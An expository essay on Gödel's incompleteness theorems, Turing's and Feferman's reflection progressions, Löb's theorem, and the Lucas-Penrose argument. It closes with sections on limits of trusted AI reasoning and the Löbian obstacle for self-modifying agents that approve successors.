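These definitions assign a theory to lim(e) even if e does not meet the condition, and that theory can be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an example. A program can refer to its own code, by a construction much like the diagonal lemma, so there is a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). T(lim(e)) then includes T(suc(lim(e))), which has Con(T(lim(e))) as an axiom. T(lim(e)) therefore proves its own consistency,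 so it is inconsistent. A person who mistook this for a correct notation would reach a contradiction, even though they had added only consistency statements to PA.

If PA is sound and the notation is correct, the theory is sound. But recognising a correct notation can be hard. If e is the program that outputs the usual notation for n on input n, then lim(e) obviously stands for ω. Recognising that a notation for ε₀ is correct requires the judgement on which Gentzen's consistency proof depends, that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. In general, correctness is a claim about all infinite sequences, which the language of arithmetic cannot express.

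In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing showed that no mechanical test identifies the correct notations. If there were one, a program could list them all and join the orderings they describe into one longer ordering. That ordering would also have a correct notation, but the list would not contain it.

Turing nevertheless saw an advantage in such systems. He divided mathematical reasoning into "intuition", making judgements without conscious steps of reasoning, and "ingenuity", arranging propositions so that the intuitive steps are beyond serious doubt. Since Gödel's theorem shows that no formal system eliminates intuition, he wanted to isolate it. In a sequence of theories indexed by notations, every step is mechanical except the judgement that a notation is correct.

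### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing asked whether every arithmetical problem has a solution at some stage. He proved that this holds for Π1 sentences, because for every true Π1 sentence θ, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves θ. This seems to show that if Goldbach's conjecture is true, we could prove it just after the first infinite stage by repeatedly accepting consistency.

The proof depends on a peculiar choice of notation. The sentence θ states that every number passes some mechanical check. Let e be a program that, on input n, checks the numbers from 0 to n. If they all pass, e outputs the usual notation for n. If any of them fails, e outputs suc(lim(e)), as in the example of the bad notation. Write ℓ for lim(e). The following argument uses only PA:

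1. Suppose θ is false. Then some number m fails the check.
2. On every input from m onwards, e outputs suc(ℓ), so T(ℓ) includes T(suc(ℓ)).
3. Con(T(ℓ)) is an axiom of T(suc(ℓ)), so T(ℓ) proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.
4. Hence, if T(ℓ) is consistent, θ is true.

T(suc(ℓ)) has Con(T(ℓ)) as an axiom, so it proves θ. If θ is true, e outputs the usual notations for 0, 1, 2, … and never switches, so ℓ is a correct notation for ω and suc(ℓ) is a correct notation for ω + 1.

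To rely on this proof of θ, a person must know that ℓ is correct. This requires knowing that e never switches, which is the same as knowing that θ is true. If θ were false, T(suc(ℓ)) would still prove it, because the theory would be inconsistent. The construction produces a "proof" of every Π1 sentence, true or false, so it is no evidence for any of them. Turing wrote that the completeness theorem "is of no value". His example was Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved. One of his systems proves it if it is true, but anyone who accepts the required notation has already assumed the theorem.

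The proof does not use the long series of consistency statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the same trick works with PA alone. One can describe the axioms of PA by the condition "x is an axiom of PA, or θ has a counterexample and x is the sentence 0 = 1". If θ is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. But PA can prove that if the system described this way is consistent, then θ is true. Turing's theorem needs stage ω + 1 only because O has a single notation for each finite stage, so an artificial description cannot be introduced before ω.

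The example supports Brauer's view that people accept a theory under a particular description of its axioms. If θ is true, someone who has accepted Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on accepts every axiom of T(ℓ). They may still not know whether T(ℓ) is consistent, because they don't know that its axioms are the ones they have accepted.

Turing had also hoped to measure the "depth" of a theorem by the smallest ordinal at which it becomes provable. This measure makes sense only if two notations for the same ordinal always give the same theorems. But he proved that, for almost any reasonable system of notations, a sequence of theories with this property cannot be complete.

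### What consistency and local reflection leave out

Turing also expected his sequence to prove every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the condition on x and y. The twin prime conjecture has this form, which logicians call Π2. He had no proof, and he turned out to be wrong. The sequence misses some true Π2 sentences even if each step adds local reflection instead of a consistency statement.

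Let T⁺ be PA together with all true Π1 sentences. No program can list the axioms of T⁺, but T⁺ gives an upper bound on what the stages can prove. Suppose every theorem of some stage T(b) is a theorem of T⁺. The next stage adds the conditionals Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, where Prov expresses provability in T(b). If T(b) proves A, so does T⁺, and the conditional follows. If T(b) does not prove A, then ¬Prov(⌜A⌝) is a true Π1 sentence and therefore an axiom of T⁺, and the conditional follows from it. So every theorem of the next stage is also a theorem of T⁺. Limit stages only combine earlier ones, so no stage with a correct notation proves anything that T⁺ does not.

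T⁺ does not prove every true Π2 sentence. A sentence is a theorem of T⁺ if it has a proof whose additional premises pass every check. This condition has the form "there is … such that for every …", and no condition of that form is met by exactly the true Π2 sentences.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that if each step adds uniform reflection for the theory before it, then every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage along a suitable notation. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that his difficult proof uses repeated reflection to simulate a version of Schütte's rule with infinitely many premises.

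Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof. It uses computable orderings, meaning orderings of numbers in which a program can tell which of two elements comes first. For a given sentence φ, the proof has three steps:

1. Construct a computable ordering that has no infinite descending sequence if and only if φ is true.
2. Show that φ is provable in PA with the addition of induction along this ordering for all arithmetical formulas.
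3. Show that repeating uniform reflection along the ordering, with one more element added at the top, proves that induction.

The last step shows why uniform reflection is so powerful. Suppose the theory at stage b proves, for each c before b, that induction holds up to c. If the next theory proves that stage b has all these proofs, then uniform reflection for stage b yields the general statement that induction holds up to every c before b, and induction up to b follows immediately. Löb's theorem lets PA carry out this argument for all stages without first assuming that the ordering has no infinite descent.

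The number of stages depends on the form of the sentence. In the table, a Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with a universal block.

| What each step adds | How the stages are described | True sentences covered | Length that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Turing) | notations in O | Π1 | ω + 1 |
| Uniform reflection (Feferman) | notations in O | all arithmetical | below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) |
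| Uniform reflection (Pakhomov and colleagues) | notations in O | Π₂ₙ₊₁ | ω^(n+1) + 1 |
| Uniform reflection (Pakhomov and colleagues) | notations in O | all arithmetical | below ω^ω |
| Uniform reflection (Pakhomov and colleagues) | computable orderings | Π₂ₙ₊₁ | ω^n + 1 |

The bound for computable orderings is sharp. For each n ≥ 1, some true Π₂ₙ sentence is unprovable along every computable ordering of length at most ω^n that PA proves to be linear. The bound ω^ω for notations in O is also sharp. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that ω^(n+1) + 1 is optimal too, but they do not prove it.

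A Π2 sentence counts as Π3 if we add a quantifier over an unused variable. So if the twin prime conjecture is true, iterating reflection along some computable ordering of length ω + 1 is enough to prove it, and the same length is enough for every other true Π2 sentence. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore regard Feferman's theorem as partly a negative result, because it shows that the least number of reflections needed to prove a sentence does not measure its strength. The measure works if we allow only natural notations, and proof theorists use it that way.

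As in Turing's theorem, the notation encodes whether the sentence is true. For a Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence φ, the construction yields an ordering of length ω^n if φ is true. If φ is false, it yields a longer ordering that contains a copy of the rational numbers and therefore has infinite descending sequences. PA proves that the ordering is linear in either case. The person must find out whether it has infinite descending sequences, which is equivalent to finding out whether φ is false.

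Feferman proved that repeated uniform reflection yields every arithmetical truth along some paths through O. Following one of these paths would avoid the need to choose a new notation for each sentence. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such path has even a Σ¹₁ definition, which means a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …" followed by an arithmetical condition. So no program can generate such a path, and no formula of arithmetic can define one.

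### Autonomous progressions

The completeness theorems allow someone who already knows the answer to choose the notation. Following a proposal by Georg Kreisel, Feferman also studied autonomous progressions, in which a person may use a stage only after proving, at a stage already reached, that its notation is correct. This rules out Turing's trick, because a proof that ℓ is correct would already yield a proof of θ.

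Arithmetic has no single sentence stating that a notation is correct, so the natural requirement for a progression based on PA is a proof of induction along the notation for arithmetical formulas. With the standard notations, PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, so the person may apply uniform reflection any number of times below ε₀. A single application gives induction up to ε₀ itself, and the ordinary methods of PA then extend this to every ordinal below ε₁, the next ordinal ε for which ω^ε = ε. In general, α applications give induction below ε_α, the ordinal with index α in this series. The first round therefore ends at the ordinal whose index is ε₀. The person may then apply reflection any number of times below that ordinal, and so on. The limit of these rounds is the first ordinal κ for which ε_κ = κ, so the person can reach every ordinal below κ but not κ itself.

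Feferman's best-known autonomous progression uses stronger systems that also cover sets of numbers. The sets form levels, and the definition of a set may refer only to sets of lower levels. Łełyk and Nicolai describe the progression as his way of characterising the mathematics implicit in accepting the natural numbers. In the mid-1960s Feferman and Schütte independently found that it ends at an ordinal called Γ₀. The definition of Γ₀ uses a series of functions on ordinals, the first of which takes α to ω^α. The second function lists the ordinals that the first leaves unchanged, which are ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. The third lists the ordinals that the second leaves unchanged, beginning with κ, and the series continues through the ordinals. Γ₀ is the first ordinal greater than 0 that one cannot reach from smaller ordinals by addition and these functions.

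Łełyk and Nicolai also apply their account of implicit commitment repeatedly. If accepting T commits a person to a stronger theory, they can apply the same principles to that theory. If they recognise that the whole procedure is legitimate, they should be able to continue past its limit. Łełyk and Nicolai prove that this yields uniform reflection at every stage below ω² and conjecture that it reaches at least every stage below ω^ω. The construction fixes a standard notation for a large ordinal in advance, so it does not show that the person is committed to regarding that notation as correct.

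### What a rule for continuing cannot reach

Let A be the theory containing everything provable at some stage of the autonomous progression that starts from PA. A program can list the theorems of A by searching the stages already reached for proofs that further notations are correct, and adding the corresponding stage whenever it finds such a proof. If PA is sound, so is A. But A then has its own true Gödel sentence, which no stage of the progression proves. Someone who understands why the rule leads only to truths can accept Con(A), but the rule itself does not allow that step.

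The same argument applies to any rule that a program could follow, provided that the rule never accepts an incorrect notation. The resulting theorems form a single system whose axioms a program can list, and the system's canonical Gödel sentence is true but not among them. Escaping this limit requires a more open policy, such as accepting the consistency of every theory that has a correct notation. By Turing's theorem, this policy covers all true Π1 sentences, which no consistent system of that kind can do. But the policy does not tell a person which notations are correct, and in Turing's cases, finding out requires settling whether the Π1 sentence in question is true.

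This partly supports Dummett's claim that the grounds for asserting something about all numbers are indefinitely extensible, since no listed system covers everything the open policy permits. It also supports Wright's reply that we can describe such grounds once and for all, because "the consistency of a theory with a correct notation" is such a description. However, we cannot give a mechanical test for when the description applies. To use repeated Gödel sentences to support their claim about machines, Lucas and Penrose would have to show that mathematicians can recognise correct notations that a machine cannot, and the completeness theorems provide no evidence of this.

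How much further trust each step requires depends on why a person took the first one. If they believe that PA is sound, they already have grounds to accept every stage whose notation they know to be correct, because soundness carries over from each theory to the next and to the theories at limit stages. If they accepted Con(PA) only because they trusted PA, they must come to trust each new theory in turn, and at stage ω they must trust infinitely many at once.

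## Whether a reasoner can accept its own Gödel sentence

A person who accepts Con(PA) moves from PA to a stronger system, so the Gödel sentence they have accepted is that of their previous system. If a reasoner's arithmetical beliefs, including any Gödel sentences they have already accepted, are exactly the theorems of a consistent formal system, those beliefs do not include that system's canonical Gödel sentence. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that people can recognise the truth of any such sentence, and that the human mind is therefore not a machine.

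### A system with its own consistency as an axiom

Suppose someone trusts PA and wants to add an axiom that expresses this trust. Con(PA) is the cautious choice, but it covers only PA, and the person may want an axiom that covers everything they accept, including the axiom itself. The resulting system S would be PA plus the statement "S is consistent".

The definition looks circular, but the diagonal lemma shows that there is such a system. "PA together with the sentence that has code x is consistent" is a formula of arithmetic with one free variable, so there is a sentence σ for which PA proves

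σ ↔ Con(PA + σ).

S is PA + σ, and it proves Con(S) from the axiom σ. Since S contains PA, the second incompleteness theorem applies to it, so S is inconsistent.

This happens even if PA is sound. The new axiom σ states that PA + σ is consistent, but adding σ to PA makes it inconsistent, so σ is false and PA proves ¬σ. The person was right to trust PA and would have been right to add Con(PA). Their mistake was to add an axiom that asserts the consistency of PA together with that same axiom.

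### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem extends this limit from consistency to every claim of the form "if T proves A, then A". In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence that, unlike G, is equivalent in T to its own provability. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general result:

If T proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, then T proves A.

Henkin's sentence meets the condition by construction, so T proves it.

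The following proof comes from *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Here □A means Prov(⌜A⌝), whereas in Brauer's argument the box stood for certainty. The proof needs only the diagonal lemma and the conditions P1 to P3. P1 is the rule that if T proves A, then T proves □A. P2 is □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and P3 is □A → □□A.

Assume that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(x) → A, supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Each of these lines is then a theorem of T:

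1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → A), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □L → □(□L → A), from line 3 by P2.
5. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 4 by P2.
6. □L → □□L, by P3.
7. □L → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A, by assumption.
9. □L → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by P1.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which "proves" that Santa Claus exists by using the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If that sentence is true, then the conditional and its first half both hold, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable in T". This removes the paradox, because T cannot in general infer A from □A. The assumption in line 8 permits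 that inference for one sentence A, and the argument then proves A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves Con(T), which is ¬□(0 = 1). By elementary logic, T then proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □A → A. Then T + ¬A proves ¬□A, meaning that T does not prove A. T + ¬A also proves the elementary fact that T does not prove A exactly when T + ¬A is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬A is therefore inconsistent, so T proves A.

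### Using proofs and endorsing them in general

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only when it already proves A, and the conditional then follows trivially. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4". If PA is consistent, it does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so it does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". The same is true of Goldbach's conjecture if PA leaves it undecided.

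Someone who reasons in PA can still rely on proofs. When they have a proof of A, they can assert A without appealing to a general principle about PA. But for a sentence still in question, they have no proof that it is true if PA proves it. Franzén's example of the twin prime conjecture illustrated the same difference.

The difference also affects what a reasoner can safely add to T. Suppose they adopt the rule that once T has proved □A, they may conclude A. If T proves no false Σ1 sentence, this rule adds no new theorems, because □A is then true and T already proves A. Adding the conditional □A → A for every A does add new theorems, including Con(T). The resulting system is stronger, but it has unproved conditionals of its own. If the added conditionals refer instead to provability in the enlarged system, as the axiom of S did, the enlarged system proves every sentence, by Löb's theorem.

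*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) moves the problem from proof to belief. In KD45, the usual logic of belief, an agent believes every theorem of the logic and whatever follows from its beliefs. It also believes that it holds those beliefs, and it never believes a contradiction. The first three conditions correspond to P1, P2 and P3, so Löb's theorem holds for belief if the language also contains self-referential sentences. "The agent does not believe a contradiction" is a theorem, so the agent believes it, and by Löb's theorem the agent then believes a contradiction. The standard logics of knowledge have a similar defect, because they include the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the agent knows every sentence.

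Ahrenbach concludes that these logics do not fit agents who understand self-reference, and that one of the axioms must be dropped. An agent can still be consistent, but a contradiction follows if it must also believe in its own consistency while being perfectly logical and perfectly aware of its beliefs.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's theorem disproves mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. He reasoned that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true but that we can see to be true. If he is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*).

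In outline, the argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a machine produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that a certain mathematician can establish. Let T be the system with these theorems.
2. By following Gödel's reasoning, the mathematician sees that the canonical Gödel sentence G of T is true.
3. G is then one of the sentences the mathematician can establish, so T proves it.
4. But a consistent T does not prove G.

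The obvious difficulty is in step 2, because Gödel's reasoning establishes G only if T is consistent. Lucas answered by presenting the argument as a contest with a mechanist who offers a particular machine as a model of Lucas's mind. If the machine is inconsistent, it produces every sentence, including 0 = 1, so it is a poor model of someone who rejects 0 = 1. The mechanist must therefore vouch for the machine's consistency, and Lucas can then assert its Gödel sentence without showing this himself.

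Penrose defended a version of the argument in 1989 and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) distinguishes two arguments in the later book and finds the second, which most readers had ignored, more interesting. The second argument does not require a mechanist's assurance that the mathematician is a formal system T. The mathematician reasons, "I do not know whether I am T. But I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound. So if I am T, then T is sound, and so is the system T′ formed by adding the statement that I am T. The Gödel sentence of T′ is then true. I reached this conclusion by assuming that I am T, and T′ should prove whatever I can conclude from that assumption. But if T′ is sound, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not T."

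This is the strongest form of the argument, because the mathematician needs to know only that T would be as sound as they are.

### What the mathematician has established

Hilary Putnam had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1960. He observed that a person given a machine that generates the theorems of T can prove that if T is consistent, then G is true, but T can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person would have to prove that T is consistent, which they probably could not do for a very complicated machine. George Boolos made a similar reply to Penrose in 1990. He suggested that, for all we know, we may be in the same position with set theory as Frege was with his own system before he received Russell's letter.

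This reply also applies to Lucas's contest. The mechanist's claim that T is consistent is a hypothesis about a machine, and Lucas accepts it on the mechanist's word. If that is a good enough reason for him to accept Con(T), a machine could add Con(T) to its axioms for the same reason. Its system would then be T + Con(T), which proves G, so Lucas's advantage over the original machine comes from information that machine lacked.

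Penrose's second argument avoids that objection, but its assumption is too strong. The mathematician claims to know that all their mathematical reasoning is sound, which must include the reasoning that uses this claim. The same kind of self-endorsement made S inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, it leads to a contradiction for any reasoner whose beliefs satisfy P1 to P3, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The premises therefore conflict even without supposing that the mathematician is T, so the contradiction is no reason to reject that supposition in particular. "My reasoning is sound" also needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth, and without restrictions that notion leads to the liar paradox.

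Schwarz makes a related argument about knowledge in the 2025 blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. Schwarz adds to PA a predicate K for "I know that" and the principle that what I know is true, K(⌜A⌝) → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N that is provably equivalent to ¬K(⌜N⌝). If I know N, then N is true, so I don't know N. Hence I don't know N, and since N is equivalent to this, N is true. I have now proved N from premises I seem to know, so I should know N, but the same proof shows that I don't.

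This puzzle, the Knower paradox, does not assume that a machine could list what I know. Schwarz thinks the easiest way to avoid it is to deny that I can come to know N by working through its proof. Lucas's argument makes the same assumption about G, so its contradiction may have nothing to do with machines. Schwarz also suspects that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent.

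A reader's comment on the post suggests a less drastic diagnosis, that the Knower paradox may be the liar paradox in disguise. If "I know that A" is replaced by "A is true, and the sky is blue", the same steps, together with the principle that a proved sentence is true, show that the sky is not blue. The paradox would then raise a problem about truth rather than a special problem about knowledge. Either way, Lucas's opponents do not need the Knower paradox, because Putnam's reply already applies at step 2.

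### Not knowing which machine one is

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's argument shows only that a person cannot at once be a consistent machine, identify their own program, and prove that program consistent. This is less than Lucas wanted, because a person could still be a consistent machine without knowing which one.

This ignorance is understandable because a person may accept every axiom of T without recognising the axioms in the description that Con(T) uses, as with Turing's artificial notations. The belief "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" refers to the same sentences in a different way, so it becomes a belief in Con(T) only if the person knows that T is the system of their beliefs.

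This difference came up in Schwarz's discussion of belief. Suppose that a program could list a person's mathematical beliefs, and that these beliefs are consistent with PA. Then, by Löb's theorem, PA combined with the beliefs does not prove the formal statement that the combination is consistent. Schwarz took this to suggest that nobody can consistently believe that their own mathematical beliefs are consistent. He also sketched an argument that this holds even if no program could list the beliefs, as long as the person is aware of what they believe.

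A commenter objected that the formal statement differs from the ordinary belief. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 can believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. Schwarz conceded this gap in his argument but still suspects that there is a real paradox. The objection seems right for people, who have no complete description of their own beliefs, but it is less help to a reasoner who has one.

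### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently say of a well-defined system both that they perceive with mathematical certainty that all its axioms and rules are correct, and that those axioms and rules contain all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which is a mathematical fact the axioms cannot prove.

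He inferred only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about polynomial equations that no human could ever solve. To see why, let K be the set of all arithmetical sentences that people could in principle prove, and assume that every sentence in K is true.

- If no program lists K, then no machine matches human mathematics.
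- If some program does list K, then K is the set of theorems of a sound formal system. Its canonical Gödel sentence is true but not in K, and the negation of that sentence is false, so it is not in K either. People could then neither prove nor refute the sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in the natural numbers.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine but did not claim that his theorem proves it. He allowed that a finite rule might produce everything people find evident. In that case, he said, people could never be mathematically certain that the rule produces only truths. They could at most have empirical grounds for believing it, such as a long record of correct results.

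The disjunction avoids Putnam's objection because it does not require anybody to recognise that K is consistent, but it does require K to be a definite set. People die and make mistakes, so "what people could in principle prove" has to mean what idealised people could prove, and it is unclear how far the idealisation should go. If idealised people can recognise every correct notation in Turing's sense, no program lists K, but this assumes, rather than shows, that idealised people surpass every machine.

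### A reasoner that learns its own program

Benacerraf's escape is not open to a reasoner who has read their own source code. Suppose a community of mathematicians keeps a public list of the arithmetical sentences it accepts and never deletes any. Suppose also that a program can simulate the whole community, and that the mathematicians discover this program and recognise that it simulates them. They can now write down a sentence H that is true if and only if H never appears on the list.

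The members can recognise H as a Gödel sentence, accept that H is true if their list is consistent, and leave H off the list. Gödel's reasoning proves only that conditional. One might argue that they could never recognise H, because they would then prove it and put it on the list, which would make it false. This wrongly assumes that they can prove Gödel sentences true without assuming consistency.

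Saying that they are moving to a stronger system would not help them. When a person who used PA accepts Con(PA), the sentence is about PA, which does not include this step. But the program already simulates everything the members will write after they discover it. If they never add H, H is true. If they ever add it, H is false, and a calculation would confirm that it appears on the list, so the list would be inconsistent with elementary arithmetic.

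The members may also be confident that they will never add H, perhaps because they have agreed not to. They then have good reason to think H is true, and the list no longer contains everything they accept. This is not a contradiction. Someone who must answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer be 'no'?" cannot answer correctly, but they may still understand the question and their own situation.

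The case is harder if accepting a sentence automatically puts it on the list. Then the members cannot accept H without making it false, and accepting that the list is consistent would lead them to accept H. If they are consistent and follow their reasoning through, they have to leave open both whether H is true and whether the list is consistent. People are probably not in this position, because they sometimes change their minds. The set of everything a person ever accepts is likely to contain contradictions, so no consistent system corresponds to it.

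### Accurate, trusted and human-level AI systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's construction to AI systems. Their paper, which is part of the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), considers a system that receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. Their definitions are strict:

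- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If it answers at random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trusts a system if every member assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. An accurate system that people trust will always fail on some problem that those people can solve.

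The simplest case concerns whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Let A be a deterministic system that always responds, and let D be a program that submits its own code to A. If A answers that D halts, D goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other response, D stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot answer that D halts, because D would then run forever. So A gives some other response, and D halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can give this short proof that D halts, but an accurate A can never give that answer itself.

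The general version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to respond. Instead of calling A, its program D takes as input a program p and an alleged transcript of A's work on p. If the transcript is genuine and ends with the verdict that p halts on every input, D runs p on the same input and puts "Not" before the output. Otherwise D stops at once. If A is accurate, D always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly certified. But if A certified D, there would be a genuine transcript of A doing so. Given its own code and that transcript, D would run itself on the same input again and never finish.

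Panigrahy and Sharan state that A can never certify D, without listing accuracy as a condition. The condition is necessary because a system that certifies every program would wrongly certify D. Their theorem does assume accuracy, so the omission does not affect it.

The same idea works for decidable problems. For any number n, one can construct a program that does not halt within n steps if A is accurate. Anyone who trusts A has a short proof of this, but A has to abstain if it runs for fewer than roughly n steps. Anyone could settle the question by running the program for n steps, so the obstacle here is time.

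Panigrahy and Sharan also relax accuracy to a form of calibration, in which the probability that A answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. They construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99, yet a calibrated system that always responds must abstain on it.

### What trust contributes to the theorem

The statement "D halts" plays the role of G, and the accuracy of A plays the role of consistency. The elementary part of the proof shows that if A is accurate, then D halts. Someone who trusts A takes its accuracy as a premise. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this trust to rest on a proof, on tests or on both. They also allow it to be mistaken, although in the theorem A is in fact accurate.

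The "provably correct solution" in their definition of human-level reasoning is therefore a proof from an assumption. If nobody trusts an accurate system, this argument does not show that it falls short of anyone. The system begins to fall short when people come to trust it, even though it hasn't changed. This is odd for a measure of reasoning ability, and it happens because the definition credits people with whatever they can derive from their trust in A, without crediting A with the same premise.

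Whether A could also use the premise depends on which system the premise describes. Suppose engineers build a new system, A′, by adding to A the assumption that the original A is accurate. A′ can then solve the problem that A could not, because D calls A. Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this reply and answer that one can construct a new program that calls A′. Moving from A to A′ is the step from T to T + Con(T), which leaves the new system with its own Gödel sentence.

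Suppose instead that A assumes its own answers are accurate, including those it derives from this assumption. It can then carry out the human's proof and conclude that D halts. If it gives that answer, D runs forever and the assumption is false. If it abstains, D halts and A remains accurate. Like the mathematicians with their list, A may reach the correct conclusion but be unable to give it as an answer.

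People can give the answer safely because D does not consult them. One could write a program that sends its own code to a particular mathematician, waits for a reply, loops forever if the reply is that it halts, and halts on any other reply. If the mathematician always replies and is never wrong, they cannot reply that this program halts, though it does. A machine that assumes the mathematician is accurate can prove that it halts. The theorem therefore separates a reasoner from others who trust it, whether human or artificial. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from Lucas and Penrose on this point, writing that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

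## Agents that must trust successors using the same axioms

An AI system that rewrites itself has to decide in advance whether to rely on a later reasoner that may use the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action achieves its goal, and it must decide whether to build a successor that works the same way. A property "tiles" if agents that have it choose successors that have it too. Acting only on proof fails to tile because Löb's theorem prevents the agent from approving even an exact copy of itself.

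### Why the agent cannot approve a copy

Call the first agent A, its possible successor B, and the goal G. For each action open to B, let b be the sentence that B takes that action. To approve B, A needs a proof in T that G will hold if it builds B. The natural argument goes as follows:

1. A can read B's program, so T proves that B takes an action only if T proves b → G for that action.
2. A cannot go through B's actions one at a time, because B will meet situations that A has not foreseen. A has to reason about whatever action B chooses.
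3. Suppose B takes some action. By step 1, Prov(⌜b → G⌝).
4. To conclude that G holds, A needs Prov(⌜b → G⌝) → (b → G), for every action B might take.

The last step requires local reflection for T, which leads to the Löbian obstacle. For each action, A needs T to prove that if T proves b → G, then b → G holds. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if it already proves b → G, so A could have approved the action without B. If T proved the conditional for every action, it would also prove b → G for every action, including those that would wreck the goal.

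A can check any finished proof that B hands over, so the obstacle concerns proofs that A has not seen. But if A built B to be a faster or better reasoner, B is of little use if it has to submit every proof for checking. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff a "Vingean Principle" (after the novelist Vernor Vinge) that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a MIRI report, discusses how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much smarter than it is.

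### A safety goal and a tower of three theories

A can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose the agents control a machine in a simulated world, where a program computes each state from the previous states and the agents' actions. The goal G, that no forbidden state ever occurs, is a Π1 sentence. Let T₀ be T, T₁ be T₀ + Con(T₀), and T₂ be T₁ + Con(T₁). If B finds no proof for any action, it switches the machine off, and we assume A can prove that this is safe.

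Suppose A uses T₁ and B would use T₀. A can then reason in T₁:

1. If B takes an action, T₀ proves b → G.
2. A finite calculation confirms that B takes the action, so T₀ proves b, and therefore G.
3. If a forbidden state ever occurred, a finite calculation would confirm that too, so T₀ would prove ¬G.
4. T₀ would then be inconsistent, contrary to Con(T₀). So no forbidden state occurs.

Only the last step goes beyond T₀, and it needs no more than consistency because G is Π1. The argument would fail for the existential goal "the machine will eventually finish its task", because a consistent theory can prove that the machine will finish even if it never does.

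The argument works whatever action B takes, including building a successor of its own. A tower of three theories therefore supports three generations:

| Generation | Theory it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | an agent using T₁ |
| 2 | T₁ | an agent using T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ | no agent that acts on unseen proofs in T₀ |

After two handovers, the third agent can act but cannot approve a copy of itself. If T₀ is PA, the third agent could still approve a successor that uses one of the fragments IΣₙ, because PA proves each of them consistent. This extends the descent, but each generation still has a weaker theory than the one before, even though the process is meant to produce better reasoners.

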